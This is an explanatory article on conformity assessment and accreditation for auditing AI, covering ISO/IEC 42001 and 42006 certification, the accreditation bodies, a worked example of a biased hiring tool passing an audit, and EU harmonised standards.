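# Accredited standards and conformity assessment for auditing AI systems

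## How standards, audits and accreditation fit together

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets a stated set of requirements. It can apply to a kettle, a laboratory, a welder's skill or a company's way of managing risk. It can also apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system or the company that builds one, which makes an AI audit a kind of conformity assessment. Such an audit needs written requirements for the system or company, and an auditor who knows how to check whether they are met. Outsiders can rarely judge an auditor's skill for themselves, so somebody has to check the auditor too.

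Older industries have built a chain of institutions for this. The chain starts with a standard, a published document of agreed requirements or guidance that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Auditors, laboratories and inspectors check products and organisations against the standard. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, check the auditors, laboratories and inspectors. The accreditation bodies also check one another, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish the common rules for the whole chain.

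### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the field's terms. Its basic division is by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in what is being assessed, as when a supermarket chain tests kettles before stocking them. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest.

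Even an outside consultant is doing first-party work when running a company's internal audits under that company's control. Regulators and consumer groups can count as second parties because they represent users, so even a rigorous government examination of a product may not be a third-party audit in this vocabulary. The dictionary also distinguishes independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the result). An independent certifier can still lack impartiality, for instance if it fears losing a paying client.

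Testing, inspection and auditing are different activities, though people mix them up in everyday speech. A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For example, a technician boils a kettle and measures the temperature of its handle. In an inspection, the inspector examines an object and decides whether it conforms to requirements, and may rely on professional judgement where those requirements are general. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about a management system, process, product or service and evaluates how far it meets the requirements. Under the ISO/IEC 17000 definition, the requirements must exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. An examination without them may reveal a lot, but it is closer to research.

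After the evidence is collected, someone reviews it, makes a decision and issues a statement. The edition from SIST (2020), Slovenia's standards body, names the statement according to who issues it. A supplier's own statement is a declaration. A second party's statement has no special name. A third party's statement that something meets a standard is a certification, and the organisation that audits and issues certificates is a certification body. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a certification body, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial for a stated scope. None of these statements is a legal guarantee in itself.

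ISO/IEC 17000 uses "attestation" as an umbrella term for all such statements. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a practitioner's report on whether a subject meets stated criteria, and they issue that report under their own professional rules, without ISO accreditation. The two professions now overlap. A Japanese Standards Association briefing, *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), records a fear that law and audit firms could marginalize the established conformity assessment bodies as demand grows for legal compliance audits and for assurance of company disclosures.

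### How a standard gets written

Countries, not companies, vote at ISO and IEC, and each takes part through a national body, such as DIN in Germany. Each country has one vote in the two organisations' joint committees, including the one for AI. For each committee, a national body chooses to be either a participating member, which must vote, or an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. Working groups of experts draft the standards. Participating members appoint most of these experts, who serve in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their country.

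Other organisations can take part through liaison status. ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, dates from 1970. ISO lists among its liaisons the International Federation of Accountants, the World Anti-Doping Agency and TIC Council, the trade association of the testing and certification industry. Certifiers therefore help write the rules they must follow.

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure and are the first single rulebook for both organisations. A project starts with a proposal, usually from a national body or a committee, and a ballot that lasts 12 weeks by default. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit to providing experts.

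A working group then writes a working draft and turns it into a committee draft. National bodies get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must answer every comment. New drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any group with an important stake. The committee's leadership decides which stakes are important. It must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it need not succeed, and the objector can appeal but has no veto. An objection from a minor participant can be recorded in the minutes without further action.

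All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose participating members vote 23 to 7 in favour and ten other national bodies split evenly. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because 12 of the 40 votes, or 30 per cent, are against.

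A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee wants to make them, it can prepare a final draft for a six-week vote with the same two thresholds, after which nobody may alter the technical content. National bodies can republish the finished text as a national standard, and in Europe they often must. For example, the members of the European standards organisations had to adopt ISO/IEC 17000 by December 2020 and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

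The time allotted to procedural steps explains much of the delay. The four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks at their default lengths. The secretariats may use up to 54 more weeks to compile comments, prepare texts and publish, for a total of up to 92 weeks. This total excludes any second round and the time experts need to write a first draft and settle their disagreements. Under the new rules, in force since 5 October 2026, the central offices cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. In a circular to its committees, ISO (2026) calls this timeline stricter than before. Preliminary work can take up to two years before the 36 months begin. For subjects still under development, committees can instead publish a Technical Specification, which does not require an enquiry vote.

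Money affects who takes part in writing standards. Dues from national bodies fund most of the work of the Geneva offices. ISO/IEC also counts experts' time and travel as part of the total cost, but employers tend to pay for these, which favours large companies over charities and small firms. Readers have to pay too. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, is 27 pages long and costs 179 Swiss francs (ISO, 2012).

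### The ISO/IEC 17000 family

CASCO writes standards for organizations that assess conformity but does no assessments itself. It has separate standards for different functions, such as testing and auditing, because they require different skills. A laboratory that measures leakage current well is not necessarily able to audit how a firm handles complaints.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Edition |
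|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | 2017 |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems, meaning how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and corrects faults | 2015 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | 2012, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | 2017 |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | 2026 |
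| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify persons, such as welders | 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims | 2019 |

Verification, in the last row, means confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, such as a company's figure for last year's emissions. Validation means confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Committees can supplement the general standards with requirements for a particular field, as they did in ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems.

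In spring 2026, ISO published new editions of its standards for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons (ISO/IEC 17024), which had not changed since 2012 (ANAB, 2026). European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* highlights a simpler test of independence for inspection bodies, with two categories instead of three. The new ISO/IEC 17024 addresses the use of AI in the certification process. JSA reports that certifiers who use AI tools must check the output, keep suitable human oversight and have staff able to handle the tools. These requirements apply to certifiers' own use of AI and do not cover the auditing of AI systems.

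Accreditation bodies and the organisations they accredit take years to adopt a new edition of a standard. Inspection bodies have a three-year transition period, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, and an accreditation body must reassess each of them within that time. In *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards*, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, asked applicants to wait while it rewrote its forms and planned training for its assessors. The revision of ISO/IEC 17065 is more limited and reached the final draft stage in 2026, with German comments open until 28 October (DIN, 2026).

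### Who checks the accreditation bodies

An accreditation body can draw its authority from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market, but none of these shows a foreign buyer that the body does careful work. Accreditation bodies therefore use peer evaluation, in which evaluators from other accreditation bodies examine the body against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups, such as European Accreditation, support these evaluations. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", and signatories treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

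Until the end of 2025, two organisations each ran a worldwide arrangement. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection, while the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered validation, verification and the certification of management systems, products and persons. According to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC, they decided in October 2019 to merge, and 156 accreditation bodies were among the first members of their successor. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, began full operations on 1 January 2026 with a single arrangement that covers everything the two old ones did.

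Certificate holders will notice little for now. Existing accreditations stay valid, and according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the old IAF and ILAC marks are expected to remain in use until 1 January 2029 or later.

The merger does not add another layer of supervision. The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain check each other, and this works as long as they care more about the arrangement's reputation than about sparing a colleague. They have a real incentive to do so, because a lax member devalues everyone's certificates, but the incentive does not guarantee that they will.

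### One kettle through the whole chain

For example, a manufacturer may want to sell a new electric kettle at home and abroad. An existing standard for kettles sets, among other requirements, a maximum handle temperature and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. National bodies voted for that standard years ago, but the committee that wrote it does not certify this particular kettle.

The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory. The laboratory boils them, measures the handles and signs a test report, which covers the samples on the bench and nothing else. A certification body reads the report, perhaps sends someone to see whether the factory builds every kettle like the samples, and signs a certificate that the model meets the standard. How many samples to test and how often to revisit the factory are matters for the certification scheme, the set of rules that lays down what to assess,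 against which requirements and by what method. The scheme's owner may be a public authority, a trade association or the certification body itself. The manufacturer signs a declaration of its own, a first-party statement that the kettle conforms. (For some products European law requires an assessment by a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state designates for the purpose.)

Neither the laboratory nor the certification body can vouch for its own competence, so an accreditation body assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and the certification body against ISO/IEC 17065. It gives each an accreditation certificate that states a scope, such as "household electrical appliances". Peer evaluators have also assessed the accreditation body, and their findings allowed it to sign the mutual recognition arrangement. A retailer abroad who sees the certificate and the accreditation mark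 therefore has good reason not to pay for the tests again, though a foreign regulator may still have its own rules.

Suppose the handle burns a customer. If the laboratory misread its thermometer, the test report was wrong. If the manufacturer switched to a cheaper plastic after certification, its declaration was false, and the certification body may have missed the change on its visits. If the laboratory never had a reliable thermometer, the accreditation body should have noticed. But the committee may also have set the permitted temperature too high, in which case the handle could burn the customer even though the test report, declaration, certification and accreditation were all sound.

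### What accreditation vouches for

Accreditation offers no protection against that last failure. Assessors who accredit a certification body examine its competence and impartiality against ISO/IEC 17065. They do not check whether the standard sets the right temperature limit for a kettle handle, so a competent auditor can correctly apply a standard that is too lenient. The committee set that limit by consensus and ballot, which record what the participants could accept. For kettles, that is probably a decent proxy for safety, since manufacturers and safety engineers have long experience of what goes wrong. It is a weaker proxy in a young field, where there is less experience to draw on and fewer of the affected people take part.

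Accreditation attests to competence only within a stated scope. A body accredited to certify management systems may have no accreditation for products, so a buyer learns little from the word "accredited" on a letterhead without seeing the scope. The global body has rules for such claims, which ANAB says cover both the use of the body's mark and how organisations describe their accredited status. A management system certificate also does not show that the company obeys the law because, as JSA notes, direct verification of legal requirements is outside the scope of ISO/IEC 17021-1.

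A sensible requirement can also be of little use to an auditor. If a standard requires only that a kettle's handle "remain comfortable", two competent laboratories can test the same kettle and disagree. They are much less likely to disagree if the standard specifies a temperature, a point on the handle and a boiling time. ISO/IEC 17007 gives guidance on writing testable requirements to anyone who drafts standards or regulations, and ISO issued a new edition in March 2026.

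## ISO/IEC 42001 and the accreditation of AI management system certifiers

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It has the most complete chain of certifiers and accreditation bodies of any AI standard. Accreditation bodies in several countries now assess the certifiers that certify organisations against it.

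An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for AI. ANSI, the American standards institute to which ANAB belongs, states in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not certify products or services". A company that makes a hiring tool can therefore have its management system certified, but not the tool itself.

### What the standard requires

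The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that they follow the same order as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company already certified to either can extend its existing procedures.

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to determine whether it develops, supplies or uses AI, who has a stake in that AI and what they need. The organisation then sets the scope of its management system. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide money and staff.

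Most of what is specific to AI is in clause 6, on planning. The organisation assesses risks and sets its own criteria for which are acceptable. It also does an impact assessment of how a system's use or foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment can easily centre on the organisation's own goals, while the impact assessment covers people outside it, such as rejected job applicants. The organisation then chooses controls to treat the risks, and managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

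Clause 7 covers support, such as training and record-keeping. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat both assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Clause 10, on improvement, requires the organisation to correct anything that goes wrong, find the cause, look for similar faults elsewhere and check that the remedy worked.

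None of these clauses sets a maximum error rate, a minimum accuracy or a measure of fairness. The organisation chooses its own, and the auditor checks that it chose them by a proper method and acts on them. (This focus on an organisation's own objectives is one reason why Europe's standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the EU AI Act requires.)

Annex A adds a list of 38 controls, which are specific measures an organisation can take against the risks it has found.

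| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing power and people behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system and the criteria for using those tests |
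| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to a system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

The life cycle controls come closest to addressing how a model actually behaves, but the organisation still decides which tests to run and what counts as a pass. Annex A contains no technical security controls, which according to AI Era are left to ISO/IEC 27001. This helps explain why companies often seek the two certificates together.

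### Scope and the statement of applicability

The organisation makes two choices that largely decide what the auditor examines. The first is the scope, which may cover the whole company or only some of its sites, services or roles. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business AWS announced a certificate that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, but not Rekognition, which analyses images and faces. A company can widen its scope later, as the advertising-measurement firm IAS did when it added its tools for measuring attention and detecting ad fraud.

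The organisation also chooses its controls. It compares the controls it needs with Annex A and records the result in a statement of applicability, with reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave out controls that do not fit and add its own. For example, a firm that only uses bought-in AI could reasonably exclude several controls on development. The auditor can challenge a weak justification but does not hold every client to a fixed list of controls.

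Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can cover very different things. A customer needs the scope and the statement of applicability to see how they differ. The scope is on the certificate, but companies often keep the statement private.

### From application to certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, a client applies and describes its sites, staff, activities and desired scope. The certification body then decides whether it is competent to do the audit, how many days the audit needs and whom to send.

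In stage 1, auditors review the client's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. The documents include the scope, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. The auditors also check that the client has begun its internal audits and management reviews, and they tell it about any weakness that could become a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) in stage 2.

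Stage 2 tests whether people do what the documents describe. Auditors interview staff, watch work and read records. According to AI CERTs, a training company, they also trace model releases back to approvals, test results and sign-offs. Auditors check only a sample, so a clean result means they found no nonconformity in that sample.

For a minor nonconformity, such as a missing training record, the client needs an acceptable plan to correct it. A major nonconformity, such as a missing impact assessment for the main product, casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The client must fix it before certification, and the certifier must repeat stage 2 if it cannot verify the fix within six months of that stage.

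Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a fuller recertification audit before it expires. Each surveillance audit covers only part of the management system. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The certifier can also make extra visits and suspend or withdraw the certificate.

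Dynascale, an Isle of Man technology group that sells AI and workforce-management tools, had a combined audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 in 2026. The auditors recorded no nonconformities, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). This is a good result for Dynascale's management system, but it does not show how often the company's products make errors.

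### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every kind of management system, so an auditor could meet its general rules while knowing little about machine learning. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Its main clauses on the certification body devote more space to auditors' competence than to any other requirement (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

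Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in data protection or IT, and a year or more of work involving AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

Every auditor on a team must be able to apply knowledge of AI. The team as a whole must also know every Annex A control and understand data quality, bias, risk assessment and machine learning methods. It must know the client's technical area, which could be a type of technology such as image recognition, a use such as fraud detection, or both. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

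These requirements are reasonable for an audit of procedures. However, one year of AI-related work is little preparation for questioning a leading developer's engineers, and the standard relies on the audit team to cover gaps in an individual's knowledge. The competence rules also do not require auditors to run their own tests on a model.

An audit team leader needs supervised experience under an auditor who has already carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and few people qualify because the field is new. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, taking part in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Some teams auditing AI companies today may therefore have leaders whose experience is mostly in information security.

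Nearly half of ISO/IEC 42006 deals with audit time. A binding annex sets out how to calculate it, and another annex gives nine pages of worked examples. Certifiers compete on price, and their auditors' days are a large part of the cost. Without a common rule, a certifier could often make the lowest bid by planning the shortest audit. The standard also bars certifiers from using earlier advisory or audit-like work for a client as a reason to shorten the certification audit.

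Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out those clients' internal audits, whatever the audits are called. They may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit but may not recommend specific solutions. They also may not outsource certification work to another organisation, but they can hire individual external auditors and technical experts.

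Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a client can receive a certificate without showing the auditors its source code or raw data. Before the audit, the client has to tell the certifier what information it will withhold, and the certifier decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If not, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Withholding this information may be defensible in an audit of management, but it would be a serious gap in an audit of a model.

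Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### How ANAB and UKAS use it

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and ANAB's Accreditation Rule 59 as accreditation criteria, in addition to its general requirements for management system certifiers. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* similarly combines ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditation body's assessors review a certifier's procedures and staff records and watch its auditors audit a client, a practice called witnessing.

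*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board for certification bodies (NABCB), is an example of the paperwork involved. The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and the assessors fill in the rest. NABCB added the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements in red.

An accreditation body also needs its own AI expertise, and peer evaluation is the main regular check on whether it has enough. UKAS said it was building its approach by "bringing the right people together" and working with partners at home and abroad.

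Accrediting a certifier is separate from certifying an individual auditor. The training and certification company TRECCERT holds ANAB accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 to certify people as ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors. A certification body can count this qualification as evidence of an auditor's competence, but it does not entitle the auditor to certify a company.

### Certification before ISO/IEC 42006

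For the first 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, no final international standard covered the competence of its auditors. Accreditation bodies used ISO/IEC 17021-1 and supplemented it in different ways. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI soon reported 15 applicants.

UKAS started with a pilot, which six certification bodies had applied to join by July 2024, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). UKAS was still deciding what its own assessors needed to know, and it warned that the unfinished ISO/IEC 42006 might affect its plan to begin assessments that autumn.

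The Standards Council of Canada used the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first AI management system certifier, MHM Advisory (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). After the standard was published, the Council began moving MHM to the final requirements, and it assesses new applicants against the published text from the start. Elias Rafoul, who runs the Council's accreditation services, said the pilot had given enough evidence to set expectations for competence and witnessing.

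AWS got its certificate in this period, and so did Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in January 2025. These certificates had some value because the certifiers still had to meet general rules on impartiality and competence, but a buyer had less reason to assume that two certifiers had spent similar time or sent auditors with similar knowledge. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* says such certification "became credible" in the second half of 2025, after ISO/IEC 42006 appeared.

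Certifiers can also work without accreditation. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers, and Jose Costa of MHM Advisory also warned about cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers. Both companies have an interest in the warning because they sell the accredited alternative, but it is sound because nobody in the accreditation chain has checked an unaccredited certifier's competence or impartiality.

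### How many certifiers and certificates there are

BSI, Britain's national standards body and a commercial certifier, was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026) announced in March that it also held accreditation from ANAB and RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. ANAB has also accredited DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars. UKAS has accredited LRQA, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports that it has accredited ISOQAR too. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, has accredited Bureau Veritas, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

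MHM Advisory in Canada brings the total to seven certifiers. This is a minimum based on announcements. The accreditation bodies' registers show whether a particular certifier is accredited.

In September 2026, ANAB listed four more certifiers as applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation: ARES International Certification, CBIZ Security & Compliance, ControlCase Assessments and TÜV SÜD America. ControlCase had applied about 18 months earlier, in March 2025. Accreditation can be slow even for companies that already certify other management systems.

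The ISO Survey, the main global count of management system certificates, covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all the standards in the survey at the end of 2025. ISO 9001 accounts for 1,611,729 of them, ISO 14001 on environmental management for 739,390 and ISO 45001 on workplace safety for 599,532. The other standards, including long-established ones such as ISO/IEC 27001, share the remaining 330,000 or so, so ISO/IEC 42001 can account for only a small part of accredited certification. The survey does not count unaccredited certificates.

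AI Governance Handbook lists Anthropic, IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS announced its certificate two months before Anthropic's, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first. Google Cloud, Microsoft and the security company Darktrace also hold certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to a company's AI management system, so a list like this can mislead. The entry for Granite reads as if IBM's models themselves had passed an audit. Anthropic's certificate also covers its management system and is not a finding that any version of Claude is safe.

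An audit of a management system can support the claim that a company has a working process for dealing with safety, but whether a system is safe depends on what that process found and what the company did about it. Publicity tends to blur this distinction. IAS wrote that its certification shows customers that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described the standard as a framework for governing AI while "ensuring that systems are safe".

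### A hiring-software firm that passes

Companies that sell AI for employment seek these certificates. G-P (2026), which helps companies hire staff abroad, announced its own in June 2026 and linked it to "responsible AI-driven global hiring solutions". The following example uses an invented firm to show what such a certificate may not establish.

The firm has 60 employees and sells software that ranks job applicants. Its management system covers the development and supply of that software. In its impact assessment, the firm identifies a risk that the software will overlook qualified women. It also considers age but rates that risk as low, because the software never receives an applicant's date of birth. It sets a target that the software must shortlist at least 75 per cent of qualified applicants, both overall and among men and women separately.

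The firm tests the software on past applications from 4,000 people whom recruiters had judged qualified. The software shortlists 3,200 of them, or 80 per cent, and the rates for men and women are both close to that. The firm records the result, a manager signs it and the release goes ahead.

Of those 4,000 people, 200 were over 55. The software shortlisted 100 of them (50 per cent), compared with 3,100 of the other 3,800 (about 82 per cent). It had picked up age indirectly from graduation years and long work histories. The firm never saw the gap because it never split the results by age. The group was also so small that treating older applicants like everyone else would have raised the overall figure by less than two percentage points.

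The auditors arrive and find a signed policy, a dated impact assessment, a test plan with criteria, and a report showing that the results met them. They trace two releases through the records and interview the engineers. They find one minor nonconformity, an overdue supplier review. The firm submits a plan to correct it and receives its certificate.

The certificate is correct even though the software misses half of the qualified older applicants. The auditors checked whether the firm has a process for finding and treating risks, and it does. They did not measure how the software treats people over 55, because neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the firm's own criteria required it.

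A better auditor might have caught the problem. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know about bias, and an auditor with that knowledge could ask why the firm rated the age risk as low when CVs contain graduation years. If the firm had no evidence for the rating, the auditor could record a nonconformity. But this depends on the auditor thinking of age in the few days available, so two competent teams could reach different outcomes.

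The firm could even have known about the gap, measured and documented the 50 per cent, and had a manager accept the remaining risk until the next release. The standard allows managers to accept risks under the organisation's own criteria. An auditor could question whether the decision fits the firm's policy and its commitment to meet legal requirements, but would not rule on whether it broke discrimination law.

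Certifying the software itself would work differently. A product standard might require shortlisting rates for qualified applicants to differ by no more than five percentage points between listed age groups. A laboratory would test a specific version against that limit, and this software would fail by a wide margin.

### The case for auditing the process

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 reply that product tests are also limited, because each covers only one version, one set of data and the questions that somebody thought to ask. Sartoretto argues that a management system covers all the AI that an organisation builds, buys or deploys, and so supports consistent results over time. Costa's clients want to know where their data is, what happens to it and how companies train their models, questions that no test of a system's output can fully answer.

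Suppose the hiring firm had tested its software for age bias in January, and the software passed. In March, the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it with a new version, and older applicants start to rank lower. The January test report is still accurate for the old version, but it doesn't cover the new one. A firm with a working management system would notice the supplier's change, repeat its assessments and test again. If it missed the change, customer complaints might still lead it to investigate, fix the fault and check its other products for the same fault.

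This argument is good for models that change often, as many do, but weaker for faults that nobody is looking for. A rejected applicant rarely learns why the software ranked them low and so may never complain, and the firm could faithfully repeat the same incomplete test every quarter.

Before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot to see how organisation-level controls connect to evidence about a product. One track assessed organisations' management systems and the other reviewed individual AI products and services. The pilot pointed to needs that a one-off product test could easily miss, such as inventories of the AI in use, records of where data came from and control over bought-in models. But the pilot also led the Council to conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, the Council recommends pairing the standard with a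 sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already do.

ISO (2025) confirms that certification under ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. A product certifier could accept the hiring firm's management system certificate instead of repeating that audit, and concentrate on the software. The hard part is writing the product criteria, because someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference between them is acceptable.

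No one knows whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes AI systems work better. No published study appears to compare errors, incidents or unequal treatment at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones. Audit results cannot answer this question because they measure conformity to the standard, not the effect on people outside the company. Researchers have studied older management standards such as ISO 9001 for much longer, but their results may not apply to AI.

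Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not be enough to show that certification improves AI systems, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it, and their products could be better for reasons unrelated to the audit. A more convincing study would run the same tests on companies' systems before and after certification, and compare the changes with those at companies that had applied but not yet been audited. For hiring software, the study would need results by age, sex and other groups from both sets of companies, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to publish those results.

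## Europe's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own limits, but the EU AI Act allows less freedom. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and places heavy duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The hypothetical hiring-software firm would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

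Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act require, among other things, risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure for software that ranks job applicants, for example. Legislators left that kind of detail to European standards, which are voluntary but can have legal effect.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

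Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products through laws that set essential requirements, meaning results to achieve, and standards that supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. The Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

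The Commission first sends a standardisation request to one or more of three recognised bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards. The national members put each finished draft out for public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote before publication. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft.

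The Commission then assesses the standard against the law and its own request. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own staff, who use the consultants' checklist. The checklist covers, for instance, whether tests are reproducible and whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

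When the Commission cites a standard, it creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that a system breaks the law. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited does not create this presumption.

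The Commission can later withdraw a citation. The European Parliament or a member state can trigger that decision by objecting that the standard does not fully satisfy the law.

A provider gains the presumption of conformity by following the harmonised standard and does not need a certificate. For most high-risk systems, the provider can use internal control, which means assessing its own system without an outside body. A harmonised standard therefore does not guarantee an independent audit, but it gives the provider and any authority that later checks the system a common text to work from.

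### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, with a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025, the Commission updated its request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the two bodies also missed.

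Neither deadline left much room for the normal procedure. JTC 21's quality management standard became an approved project only in October 2024, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's commentary on the draft. That was six months before the first deadline, and the national bodies' enquiry vote alone takes 12 weeks. The updated request left three months at most. Even if experts had started drafting early, they would have needed to agree almost at once.

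In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. A draft with a positive enquiry vote could go straight to publication without the formal vote, and a small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts. The measures save months, but they also remove the last vote at which national bodies could reject the text and leave the drafting to fewer people.

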